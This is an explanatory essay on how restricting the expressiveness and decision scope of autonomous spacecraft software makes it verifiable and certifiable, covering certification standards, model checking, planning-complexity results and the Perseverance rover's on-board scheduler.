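# Limiting what an autonomous system can express so that it can be certified

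## What must be shown before an autonomous system may run unsupervised

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions as it runs, without a person approving each one. Engineers who build such systems for spacecraft often keep them simple by letting the software make few decisions and by restricting the languages used to describe the spacecraft and write its plans. They usually justify this by saying that people can check a simple system before it flies. The same reasoning might apply to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over several steps by calling software tools.

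The evidence that a Mars rover's software decides acceptably has to exist before the software takes control, because operators on Earth can't stop a bad decision in time. According to NASA's *Space Communications*, a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. An order to stop therefore arrives at least 8 to 48 minutes after the rover sends the data that shows a bad decision. A rover that misjudges a slope will have finished its mistake by then. At times there is no link at all. Science News Explores' *Here's how to build an internet on Mars* explains that the Sun comes between the planets every two years or so and blocks all signals, and Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* adds that a spacecraft also loses contact when it passes behind a planet.

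Space missions used to need less of this evidence, because people made the judgements. Pecheur, who surveyed the field soon after AI software first controlled a spacecraft in 1999, described a full team of engineers watching every spacecraft from Earth and working out how to respond when something unforeseen happened. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, observe that the older scales for rating a technology's maturity were built on the assumption that a human with values and a sense of context would be in control. The trust placed in that person does not carry over to a program that takes over the job, so its builders have to earn it some other way.

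### What counts as evidence, and who accepts it

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specified system does what its users need. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) makes the same distinction, which Pecheur summarises as checking that the software "does things right" (verification) and that it "does the right things" (validation). Suppose a specification requires a rover to keep its battery above 40 per cent, and engineers show that the software always does so. They have verified the software. But if the rover needs 55 per cent to survive a winter night, it can still be lost while the software meets its specification, which is a failure of validation.

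Engineers had formally verified the humanoid robot Robonaut2, using logic-based methods to gather strong evidence that it would behave correctly. Once it was aboard the International Space Station, its joint sensors developed a fault that its software could not distinguish from high torque. The control system froze, as its safety design required, and waited for instructions from Houston. Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues (2021) use the case in *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* to argue for monitoring a system while it runs as well as analysing it beforehand. Freezing and waiting for help is tolerable in Earth orbit, but much worse where help is most of an hour away.

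Certification is formal acceptance, based on stated evidence, that a system may be used for a stated purpose. Hobbs and colleagues take their account of it from NASA's systems engineering handbook, which treats certification as an audit in which the project gives the results of verification and other work to "the appropriate certifying authority". The project does this once per design, however many units it builds. This assumes that the design stays the same. If software keeps modifying itself in service, the audited evidence describes an earlier version.

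That authority differs by field. In a NASA project, review boards give approval at set milestones, so the agency that wants to fly the mission also organises the reviews of whether its software is ready. NASA (2026) describes objective evidence that engineering and assurance teams prepare for reviews ranging from the Software Requirements Review early in a project to the Flight Readiness Review near its end. The Perseverance rover's on-board planner, for instance, had its operational readiness review in July 2023, three months before its first use on Mars.

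In civil aviation, a regulator separate from the manufacturer decides whether enough has been shown. This is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and EASA in the European Union. Manufacturers usually satisfy them by following DO-178C, a standard published in December 2011 by the industry body RTCA and recognised in FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). The circular now in force, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. Neither regulator's guidance therefore automatically excludes an unusual autonomous system, but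 its maker would have to construct an equivalent argument and persuade the regulator to accept it.

### What the standards ask for

NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2D, overlap with the aviation standard. Both require each requirement to be linked to the code that implements it, the tests that exercise that code and the results of those tests. Engineers check these links in both directions to find requirements that lack tests and code that doesn't belong in the system because no requirement calls for it. NPR 7150.2D has separate headings for this two-way traceability, safety-critical software and independent verification. Both sets of rules also address test coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. They also require predictable behaviour, because a passed test is weak evidence about the next run if the same inputs can produce a different result.

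These demands suit software in which each behaviour has its own piece of code better than software that works out its behaviour as it runs. For a program that searches for plans, the main requirement may be a single sentence: every plan it produces must reach the goals and respect the constraints. That sentence is easy to trace to a general search algorithm, and testers can run every line of the algorithm with a handful of small problems. But they will have tested hardly any of the possible plans, because the plans depend on the goals, the state of the spacecraft and the description of the spacecraft that the algorithm uses. Pecheur compares that description to a program in its own right, which the search algorithm "executes" in an unusual way.

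Aviation standards leave some room for other kinds of evidence. RTCA's DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods, which are techniques for analysing software mathematically or searching it systematically for violations of a stated property.

### Why a fixed sequence is easier to review than a decision

Operators traditionally command a spacecraft by sending it a list of instructions. For NASA's Curiosity Mars rover, they fix the order and timing of activities in a master sequence, add some margin, and check the constraints before transmitting it (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024, *Simple Planner on Mars2020*). A reviewer can read the sequence from top to bottom or run it in a simulator. NASA calls this automation, the operation of a system by "a pre-planned set of instructions", and reserves "autonomy" for the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control.

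An autonomous spacecraft typically divides the work between two programs, a planner and an executive. The planner chooses and schedules activities to reach given goals. The executive carries out the plan by starting and stopping those activities, and it reacts to events. In Remote Agent, the NASA software that flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999, the planner took a goal such as photographing an asteroid and used a model of the spacecraft's resources to produce a flexible plan. The executive then sent the commands. A third component compared sensor readings with another model to diagnose faults and suggest ways to recover.

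Pecheur gives several reasons why autonomous software is much harder to test than conventional flight software. One is that conventional software receives its orders from operators through a channel, so testers can plug their equipment into that channel and play each sequence through. Autonomous software makes its decisions in closed loops on board, which leaves testers no convenient place to steer it into the situation they want to examine.

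An autonomous system must also handle far more situations. Under conventional control, the software needs no response to most surprises, because experts on the ground will find one. An autonomous program already contains, implicitly, a response to every combination of events that might arise. A spacecraft with twenty components, each of which can be on, off or broken, has 3<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Testing one per second would take 110 years, even without varying the order in which things happen. Cardoso and colleagues conclude more generally that, unless the environment is especially simple, nobody can list all the decisions a system will face and settle the correct answers beforehand. Testing in the real environment cannot make up the shortfall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that no laboratory on Earth fully reproduces the conditions of space, and that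 a mistake during a test in orbit can be very expensive.

The remaining difficulty is that the same inputs may not produce the same behaviour, because parts of the software run concurrently and small differences in timing can change which acts first. After a year of extensive testing, Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on 17 May 1999. Within hours the team had to stop it because two threads in its executive had deadlocked, leaving both stuck waiting. The timing that triggered the deadlock had never occurred in testing. The team restarted the software two days later, and it met all its objectives. The fault was in how the executive handled concurrency. Many programs that do no planning risk the same kind of fault, so the episode is better evidence of the limits of testing than of the dangers of autonomy. Model checking, an automatic search through the reachable states of a model,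 can find such errors. NASA researchers had used it two years earlier to find an identical one in another part of the executive.

Hardware engineers add spares to guard against unreliability, but this does little for software because programs fail almost entirely from design errors. A duplicate program contains the same error and is likely to fail at the same moment, unless a separate team has written it to a different design.

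### How missions have gained approval so far

No single technique has been enough to show that an autonomous system can run unsupervised. The Autonomous Sciencecraft, which NASA flew on the Earth Observing One satellite, is probably the best case to study because it ran for more than a dozen years. The software analysed images on board and changed the plan to take more pictures where they seemed worthwhile. NASA meant it as a six-month demonstration but ended up using it as the mission's main operations software until 2017.

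Chien describes how the team made the system acceptable. They tested it on a range of simulators and hardware, in normal, abnormal and extreme scenarios. A safety review examined more than 80 ways in which incorrect operation could harm the satellite. The team ran several static analysers, which look for errors in code without executing it. They also automatically generated run-time checks for the executive from the planner's specifications of activities and resources. Operating procedures, planner, executive, basic flight software and hardware formed separate layers, and each could enforce the flight rules, the written constraints on what anyone may command the satellite to do and when. The layers below the planner could therefore stop a bad command that it issued.

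The layers were a sensible precaution, given how many errors remain after even excellent testing. Chien cites 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code for the space shuttle's avionics, among the most thoroughly checked software of its time, and 1.4 per thousand in a broader survey. The Sciencecraft had more than 100,000 lines. It would have flown with about ten defects at the shuttle's rate and about 140 at the survey's.

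In the missions Chien reviews, most of the effort went into testing and informal methods such as code reviews, design reviews and safety analyses. The formal methods used were mostly static analysers, with a few exceptions such as the model checking of Remote Agent's executive. He doubts that this mixture can keep up as autonomous systems grow more complex, because the number of test cases explodes and human review stops being feasible. He thinks formal methods may be the best hope, but they are "challenged by expressive representations".

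### The case for limiting expressiveness

Expressiveness is the range of behaviours, plans or facts that a language or system can represent. A list of timed commands describes one course of action, but a program with conditions and loops can describe many, and whoever checks it has to account for all of them. If there are too many to check, an obvious response is to restrict what the language can express.

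Engineers can limit an autonomous system in several ways. They can leave it few decisions, so that people choose the activities and the software mainly adjusts their timing. They can describe the spacecraft's parts and how they behave in a declarative model, which is kept separate from the program that reasons over it so that people and tools can examine the model on its own. They can write plans in a small language without the constructs that make ordinary programs hard to analyse. They can also check every plan against flight rules before it runs. This check covers only the plan at hand, so it is possible even when nobody can establish that the planner is correct in general.

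All of these rest on the claim that limiting what a system can express makes it easier to check at an acceptable loss of capability. The claim is plausible, but spacecraft need the things that Chien identifies as hard for formal methods: geometry and pointing, continuous quantities combined with discrete ones, and clocks of differing resolution. He also notes that practical problems rarely need the most general logics, so some expressiveness can be given up with little loss, but how much is an empirical question. In addition, the missions that flew successfully combined the limits with layered protection, long testing and attentive operators, so it is hard to tell how much of their success the limits explain.

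Checkability may also not always have been the motive. Cardoso and colleagues observe that on-board software has usually had to fit the modest computers on earlier missions. Moffi and colleagues cite the architecture that Perseverance's planner inherited and the schedule it had to meet as reasons for its simplicity. A limit that engineers adopted for such reasons may still make a system easier to verify, but the fact that they adopted it is not evidence that it does.

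## How much harder each added language feature makes checking

Computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to check statements written in many restricted languages. For some languages, an algorithm can always give an answer quickly. For others, checking can take more computation than any computer could perform, or no algorithm can give an answer in every case. Engineers can use these results to estimate how much harder an added feature will make checking, as long as they don't read the theorems too literally.

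### How a model checker examines a switch

*Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan) models a switch with an indicator lamp. The switch has three modes (on, off and broken) and starts in the off mode. At each step it receives a command to turn on, a command to turn off or no command, and it obeys unless it breaks. It can break at any step, and then it stays broken. The lamp is lit when the switch is on and dark when it is off. When the switch is broken, the model puts no condition on the lamp, which may be lit or dark.

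A state of this model consists of a mode, a command and a lamp setting. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The lamp rules exclude six, leaving twelve.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the lamp is lit only when the switch is on. The model checker begins with the three possible starting states, in which the switch is off, the lamp is dark and any of the three commands may be arriving. The property holds in all of them. The checker then applies the rules to find every state that can come next. Since the switch can turn on, stay off or break, the other nine states can all be reached in one step. In some of these the switch is broken and the lamp is lit, so the property is false. The checker reports the path to such a state so the engineer can see how the failure happens.

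If the engineer asks instead whether the lamp can be lit while the switch is off, the checker finds no such state among the twelve. It applies the rules once more, reaches no new states, and stops. Because longer runs only revisit the same twelve states, the answer holds for runs of any length, which no number of tests on a real switch could establish.

Engineers can also ask about order and time. Pecheur gives the example of a program that locks a shared resource. A checker might establish that two processes never hold the lock at once, that a process always releases it eventually, or that it does so within 30 milliseconds.

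### Why the number of states explodes

The spacecraft in the earlier example had 20 components with three modes each. With 80 such components, it would have 3<sup>80</sup> combinations of modes, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A checker that examined a billion combinations per second would need almost 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> years. This growth is known as state explosion. At the time of Pecheur's survey, good tools could handle several million states, enough for about 14 such components. Faster machines don't help much, because each extra component triples the work. A machine with a million times more speed and memory could handle only about a dozen more components.

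Symbolic model checkers often avoid the problem by handling whole sets of states at once. The condition "component 1 is broken" describes 3<sup>79</sup> of the spacecraft's combinations in four words. A symbolic checker takes a formula for the states it has reached and computes a formula for all the states that can follow. It stores these formulas in compact structures called binary decision diagrams. Pecheur describes an experiment in which researchers translated a planning model of a small robot for three checkers. The symbolic one, SMV, took 0.05 seconds, and the two that list states individually took about 30 seconds each. SMV also processed a spacecraft-related model with about 10<sup>50</sup> states in under a minute, partly because every state lay within three steps of the start. But the diagrams can also grow exponentially, so the method is not guaranteed to avoid the problem.

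Abstraction reduces the number of states by leaving out detail. Five sensors with 1,024 possible readings each have about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations. If the model records only whether each reading is high, medium or low, there are 243. Someone has to decide which details are safe to drop, and this can take longer than the check. The NASA researchers who checked Remote Agent's executive before its flight spent about one and a half working months building a model small enough for the checker, and less than a week on the verification. They found five concurrency errors. The developers considered four of them important and thought ordinary testing would have missed them.

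A suitable language can save much of that work. Simmons and Pecheur's team wrote a program that automatically translates robot task descriptions for the model checker SMV. It represents each task as three small machines with four states each, so one task has up to 64 combinations of states. The translator accepts conditions and ordering rules such as "task A finishes before task B", but not loops, recursion (tasks that start further copies of themselves) or times in seconds. Counting seconds would require a clock in the model, and every tick would multiply the states. A loop would require a separate check for each possible number of repetitions.

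### Which features cause the jumps

Planning and safety checking are the same mathematical problem. Planning involves determining whether some sequence of actions leads from the present state to a goal, and safety checking involves determining whether some sequence leads to a state that must never occur. Proving safety means proving that no plan reaches the forbidden state. Results about planning languages therefore also show how hard it is to prove that nothing expressible in a language can cause harm.

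Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a very simple planning language in which every fact is either true or false. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it starts and effects that make facts true or false. Taking a picture, for example, might require "camera warm" and make "memory free" false. He proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's length, such as its square or cube, however long the computation takes. Every known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved that this is unavoidable.

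Bylander's algorithm uses little memory but an enormous amount of time. With 100 facts there are 2<sup>100</sup> states, and a plan might have to pass through a large share of them, so no computer could write it down. The algorithm instead tries every possible midpoint between start and goal, and checks whether each half is possible by splitting it in the same way. It stores only about 100 midpoints at a time, but it tries an astronomical number of them.

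The difficulty comes from letting actions make facts false. If actions can only make facts true, a shortest plan never has more steps than there are facts, and the problem becomes NP-complete, so a computer can at least check a proposed plan quickly. If preconditions also can't require a fact to be false, a computer can find out in polynomial time whether a plan exists. But such a language can't describe memory filling up or a shutter closing. Milder limits achieve little in theory, since the problem remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Whether planning is NP-complete with just one precondition and one effect per action is still an open question, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

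Clocks add less difficulty than one might expect. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) adds a finite number of clocks to a state machine, so that a model can require a heater to run for ten minutes before a valve opens. Clock readings are real numbers, so the machine has infinitely many states, but an algorithm can still decide within PSPACE whether the machine can reach a given state. This is possible because all the clocks run at the same speed and the model compares them only with fixed numbers. The readings therefore fall into finitely many groups, where all readings in a group allow the same future behaviour, and a checker can search the groups.

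Whether an algorithm can check a design depends on what the engineer asks. Suppose the design and its specification are both timed automata. If the specification is nondeterministic, meaning that it can respond to the same inputs in several ways, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the design does only what the specification permits. Such an algorithm does exist if the specification is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same sequence of inputs in the same way.

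Battery charge and temperature rise and fall at changing rates, unlike clocks. Hybrid automata combine modes with such quantities, and reachability is undecidable for them in general. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes two restrictions, due to Henzinger and others, that make it decidable when each rate stays within fixed bounds. The model must reset a quantity whenever its rate changes, and it must never compare two quantities that change at different rates. Dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable again. The reset rule is hard to accept for a solar-powered spacecraft, because the battery charges in sunlight and drains in shadow, and its charge doesn't reset when the spacecraft crosses from one to the other.

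Numbers make checking harder even without continuous change. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) examines a language in which actions add fixed amounts to whole-number variables and preconditions compare the variables with constants or with each other. Helal and Lakemeyer credit Helmert with proving in 2002 that such planning is undecidable in general. His proof uses counters that an action can raise, lower and compare with zero. Two counters, with some true-or-false facts to record which instruction comes next, can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that always decided whether a plan exists could therefore also decide whether any given program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do.

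Planning is decidable with one numeric variable, and Helal and Lakemeyer proved that it is also decidable with two. It is undecidable with three, or with two numeric variables and a single true-or-false fact. According to *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning*, it remains undecidable even if the language bans conditions that involve several variables at once.

Hierarchical planning is undecidable even when the number of states is finite. A hierarchical planner receives tasks such as "survey the crater", along with methods for breaking each task into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, explain why having finitely many states doesn't make the problem decidable. In ordinary planning, a plan that returns to an earlier state can skip the steps in between, so the planner only has to consider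 finitely many plans. A hierarchical task may require those steps. In their example, a round trip to New York ends where it began, but a plan that skips the trip doesn't carry out the task.

The proof that planning can be undecidable uses grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. Two tasks each generate a string from a different grammar, and their actions alternate so that each symbol from the first must match a symbol from the second. A plan exists exactly when the grammars have a string in common, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars. The construction needs tasks that can contain themselves and subtasks that can interleave. Planning becomes decidable if tasks can't contain themselves, directly or indirectly, or if they must run strictly one after another.

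General-purpose programming languages allow loops, recursion and unlimited memory. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in such a language, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. For example, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program ever fires a thruster. An engineer could give it a program that performs an unrelated calculation and then fires the thruster. The answer would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes, which no algorithm can decide in every case.

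| Language | Can an algorithm always decide whether a state is reachable? | Feature responsible for the difficulty | A limit that helps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional planning | Yes, but PSPACE-complete | Actions that make facts false | Actions only make facts true | Bylander |
| Timed automata | Yes, within PSPACE | Several clocks and their combinations | Fewer clocks and smaller time constants | Alur and Dill |
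| Hierarchical planning | No | Tasks that contain themselves, with interleaved subtasks | No such tasks, or a strict order | Erol and colleagues |
| Planning with numeric variables | No | Counters without an upper bound | A fixed range for every number | Helal and Lakemeyer, citing Helmert |
| General hybrid automata | No | Quantities that change at varying rates | Bounded rates, resets at each change of rate and no comparison across rates | *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, citing Henzinger and others |
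| Arbitrary programs | No | Loops or recursion with unlimited memory | Fixed limits on loops and memory | Rice's theorem |

### Brachman and Levesque's trade-off

An AI program that relies on a reasoner needs correct answers in reasonable time. In the 1980s, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque argued that guaranteeing both becomes harder as the language used to represent facts becomes more expressive.

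One example compares two small languages for describing categories. Both can describe "a person with at least one child" or "a person whose friends are all doctors", and the reasoner has to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the smaller language, the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the descriptions' length. The larger language adds one construction, which narrows a relation from "friends" to, say, "friends who have a child". With that addition, no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

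Suppose that all of Ana's friends who have a child are doctors, and that all of her friends whose children are all lawyers are doctors too. Then every friend of Ana's is a doctor, because a friend with no children trivially fits the second description. A reasoner that compares the descriptions phrase by phrase will miss this. It has to consider friends with and without children separately, and thirty such splits can produce a billion cases.

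Bylander presents his planning results as part of this trade-off, and most of the table fits it. But how much harder a feature makes planning also depends on what the language already contains. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, start from a restricted form of hierarchical planning that is PSPACE-complete. The initial task list and every method may contain at most one task that needs further breakdown, and that task must come last. Planning remains PSPACE-complete if the initial list may contain any number of such tasks in any order. It also remains so if some methods put the task first and others put it last. If both changes are allowed, planning becomes undecidable. A team that assessed each change separately would miss this loss of decidability and approve both.

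Giving the planner more freedom can also make the problem easier. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that hierarchical planning becomes decidable if the planner may insert actions that no method calls for. This mostly fits the pattern that more expressive languages are harder to check, because allowing insertions means the methods can express fewer restrictions on plans.

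### From theorems to engineering practice

These theorems cover whole classes of problems, including contrived ones that imitate a computer, so a particular spacecraft may be much easier to check than they suggest. SMV checked a model with 10<sup>50</sup> states in under a minute, which shows that a worst case or a raw state count can be misleading. Numeric planners also solve many useful problems, although planning in their language is undecidable in general. Conversely, a decidable question may still be impossible to answer in practice. The 80-component spacecraft has a finite number of states, but listing them would take far longer than the age of the universe.

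Undecidability doesn't strictly apply to flight software, because a flight computer has limited memory and therefore a finite number of states. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible contents, which is too many to check one by one. The limits that matter in practice are much tighter, such as a loop that runs at most ten times or a battery reading with a hundred levels.

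A class of programs can also be undecidable and still contain many programs that people can prove correct individually. A program that counts down from any whole number to zero always finishes, because each step brings it closer to zero. This argument covers infinitely many starting numbers, which a model checker could never work through one at a time. Pecheur explains that theorem provers can handle such reasoning by induction in full generality, but that using them takes a lot of effort and skill, so they suit small designs and experts.

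Whether the effort of a hand-guided proof is acceptable depends on how often a new proof is needed. A team can spend a year proving a planner's search algorithm correct if the algorithm stays the same for the whole mission, but it can't spend that long on a plan the spacecraft produced a minute ago. So the case for a restricted language is strongest for things that change often and need checking without an expert present, such as plans. For a program that people write once and leave alone, a more expressive language with a hand-guided proof may be better.

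Most of the results in the table also concern whether any plan could reach some state. Checking one given plan is much easier, even if the planning language is undecidable.

A safety search that finds no path to disaster shows very little unless the search was exhaustive. Pecheur notes that planners use shortcuts and may fail to find a plan that exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* explains that, for hybrid systems, a failed search doesn't reveal whether the problem has no solution or was too hard. This matters less in planning, where an operator whose planner finds nothing can choose an easier goal.

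Even an exhaustive search establishes only what is true of the model. In the model of the switch, the lamp is always lit when the switch is on, and a checker will confirm this in every state. A real bulb can burn out, but the model has no state for that, so checking cannot reveal it. In another example, from Pecheur, a property holds for a system of four components but fails for five. Simmons and colleagues limit their tools to a program's internal correctness and exclude its interaction with the environment, which they consider very complex to model and poorly understood.

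Translating requirements into a formal language can also introduce mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a standard planning language, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the results on one benchmark had the right meaning, though these figures may not generalise beyond it. Many of the faulty translations were valid PDDL, so a planner or checker would accept them and correctly solve or check the wrong problem.

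A restricted language can make verification easier but validation harder. If it cannot describe a battery that drains faster in the cold, the engineer must approximate, and the check becomes faster partly because the model is less accurate. A team that counts only the checker's running time will overestimate the benefit of the restriction.

### Pricing a proposed feature

Suppose a team's planning language allows only true-or-false facts, and someone proposes adding battery charge as a number. The team should first list the questions that software must answer without human help, and how long it has for each. One might be whether tonight's plan keeps the charge above 40 per cent, which the spacecraft must determine within seconds. Another might be whether any plan the language permits could take the charge below 40 per cent. Engineers on the ground could use a week of computing time to answer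 that before launch.

The new feature hardly affects checking tonight's plan, because the software only has to add and subtract as it follows the steps, but it could make the question about all plans undecidable. The team should therefore consider the whole language, including the new feature, as Tang and Bercher's result suggests, and look for a limit that keeps an answer possible. If the model records charge in whole percentages from 0 to 100, the number of states stays finite but can grow by a factor of 101. Recording only four levels limits the growth to a factor of four, but a level that runs from 25 to 50 per cent can't show whether the charge has fallen below 40. The team could also limit the length of plans, which keeps planning decidable even in languages that can build infinitely many new terms from old ones, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*.

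The team can't work out from the complexity class how many hours a check will take, so it has to measure. It can build models with 10, 20 and 40 components, with and without the feature, and time the checker on each. If the time doubles whenever the number of components doubles, the team can probably use the feature. If the time doubles with every added component, the full spacecraft will take too long to check. The team should also record how long people spent preparing the models and which physical effects they had to leave out.

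Finally, the team must decide what happens when the checker runs out of time. For a safety question, the only defensible rule is to treat a missing answer as a refusal. The team can accept the feature if refusals would be rare and the spacecraft has a safe alternative. If refusals would be common, the team should tighten the limit or move the question to a stage where an expert has time to write a proof.

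## Deciding which choices to leave to the system: Perseverance's on-board planner

A team can also limit an autonomous system by leaving it few decisions. The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions and decisions within which the system is approved to act, and it determines what testers have to cover. To define one, engineers can list every decision involved in running the machine and assign each to either operators or the software. They then set bounds on the inputs the software will use to decide, and specify what it does when it reaches a bound or when none of its permitted choices works.

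The planner that has scheduled the Perseverance rover's activities since 5 October 2023 is a good example. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, have published enough about their work for readers to follow each of these four steps, although JPL doesn't describe the work that way.

### Listing the decisions and assigning them

Earlier Mars rovers followed a master sequence that fixed the timing of activities, the heating and the rover's sleep. JPL started with these decisions, each of which could stay with people or move on board. It had reason to move some of them because operators can't predict exactly how long a drive will take or how cold a motor will be, and the margins they added often left the rover awake with nothing to do.

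*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with one day's plan. The master sequence starts a set of remote observations at 11:54:30. The plan file that replaces it gives the observations a time range from 11:30 to 13:30, an expected duration of 53 minutes and a requirement that the mast and camera be warm, and leaves the rest to the planner.

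| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Which activities to request, and the commands in each | Operators | At most 100 activities in a plan |
| Which activities matter most | Operators | One priority order for each plan |
| When an activity may start and when it must stop | Operators | None from the planner |
| Exactly when it starts | Planner | The operators' time window |
| Which activities must come first or may not overlap | Operators | The conditions that the plan file can express |
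| Whether an optional activity runs | Planner | Enough time and energy |
| When the rover sleeps and wakes | Planner | Battery limits and communication windows |
| When heating starts and how long it lasts | Planner | Engineers' heating tables and measured temperatures |
| How far the battery may drain | Operators | Separate fault monitors |
| When the rover communicates | Not the planner | Separate software manages the windows |

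The battery limits include a minimum charge, a maximum charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over.

Operators can still fix an activity's start time, as the master sequence did, by shrinking its time window to a single moment. Some equipment requires operators to override the planner in this way. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a heater switch on the sample-handling arm that puts extra load on the arm when it turns on or off. The load could spoil the arm's force measurements or damage hardware, so operators force the rover to stay awake through several activities in a row, which the planner wouldn't normally do.

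The planner also has no direct control over the rover's instruments and wheels. Like the master sequence before it, it can only start and stop command sequences that operators have written (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). The program that handles sleep and wake requests from Earth also handles the planner's, and checks that sleep won't interrupt a communication window. Fault monitors for power, temperature and battery charge run at a lower level. JPL built most of these protections to catch human mistakes, but they work equally well against the planner's mistakes.

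### How the planner builds a schedule

The on-board software has two parts. A scheduler decides when activities should run, and a plan controller, which is an executive in the sense used earlier, starts and stops them. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, explain how the scheduler works:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority.
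2. It starts with the time window that operators gave the activity and removes every start time that would break a constraint. A start time might clash with another activity, for example, or draw too much power. The times left over are the valid intervals.
3. It checks whether the necessary heating fits, both before the activity and during it, and whether the rover can be awake at that time without breaking a battery limit.
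4. If everything fits, it places the activity. If not, it leaves the activity out of this schedule.
5. It takes the activity with the next-highest priority and repeats the process, without moving or deleting anything it has already placed.

Suppose a 30-minute imaging activity may start any time from 11:00 to 13:30, and the scheduler has already placed a drive from 11:45 to 12:45. The rover can't take these images while it drives, so the valid start times are 11:00 to 11:15 and 12:45 to 13:30. If the images must show where the drive ended, only the later interval remains, and the scheduler might start the imaging at 12:45.

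Suppose the next activity takes 20 minutes, must start between 12:45 and 12:50, and can't overlap with the imaging. Both would fit if the imaging started at 13:10. A scheduler that looked ahead would have detected the conflict before placing the imaging, and one that backtracked would undo the placement and try again. Perseverance's scheduler does neither, so it leaves out the 20-minute activity.

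Ten activities can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a program that tried them all might have to build a schedule for each. Perseverance's scheduler instead considers activities in the operators' priority order and builds one schedule in ten placements, though the activities may run in a different order. With 100 activities, the number of possible orders has 158 digits, but the scheduler still makes only 100 placements.

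This makes each schedule fairly easy to explain. If an activity is missing, an engineer only has to look at its constraints, the conditions at the time and the activities with higher priority. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a JPL diagnostic tool that reruns the scheduling code from conditions recorded on Mars and traces every step.

JPL's engineers also derived a formula for the scheduler's running time. If the number of heating periods and time intervals stays the same, the time grows no faster than the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities multiplies the time by at most eight. They also showed that the size of the input limits the work in each part of the algorithm, which proves that it always finishes. An early version calculated heating times with a numerical routine that repeated until it came close enough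 to an answer. Because of the analysis, the engineers replaced this routine with a table lookup, which takes constant time and is certain to finish.

### Bounding the inputs

Operators can put at most 100 activities in a plan. The scheduler works on a smaller group at a time, which JPL calls the considered set, while the rest wait. When an activity in the set finishes, the software removes it, which makes room for another. The main purpose of the considered set is to keep each scheduling run short.

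Parjan and Gaines tested this with plans of 20 activities (*In OBP We Trust*). With room for ten in the set, the first schedule contained the ten with the highest priority. In another test, the time window of one of those ten had already passed when the plan began, and the eleventh activity appeared in the first schedule. This confirmed that an activity with no chance of running doesn't take up a place.

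Temperature needs a different kind of bound because it changes continuously. A colder motor needs a longer warm-up, so the length of the heating depends on when it begins. The scheduler divides the day into ten-minute intervals (Gaines's later talk gives 15 minutes as an example) and treats the temperature as constant within each, which leaves 18 possible temperatures to consider in a three-hour window. Like the abstractions that make model checking feasible, this one can be wrong, so the plan controller reads the actual temperatures before an activity starts and can extend the heating.

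Dependencies between activities are also restricted to conjunctive normal form. Each dependency is a list of conditions that must all hold, and a condition may list alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For example, a sampling activity might require that the drive succeeded and that either a test image or a backup image has finished. The software can evaluate a dependency in a single pass once the status of each activity is available.

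JPL also had to decide what a dependency means if it refers to an activity that doesn't exist. Suppose an activity may run only if activity X is not scheduled, and there is no X in the current plan or the two before it. The requirements make this condition false, even though ordinary logic would make it true. They do the same for conditions without a "not". A mistyped activity number will therefore usually keep an activity from running, which is safer than letting it run without the intended check.

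Operating habits narrow the inputs further. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, call such habits "absolute cheat codes". For instance, most of the cameras work only in daylight, and heating the wheels is much simpler if operators promise not to order a blind drive at midnight. These limits require no extra software, but they hold only as long as people keep to them. A new team that drove at night would be outside the conditions JPL had planned for, even if the software accepted the plan.

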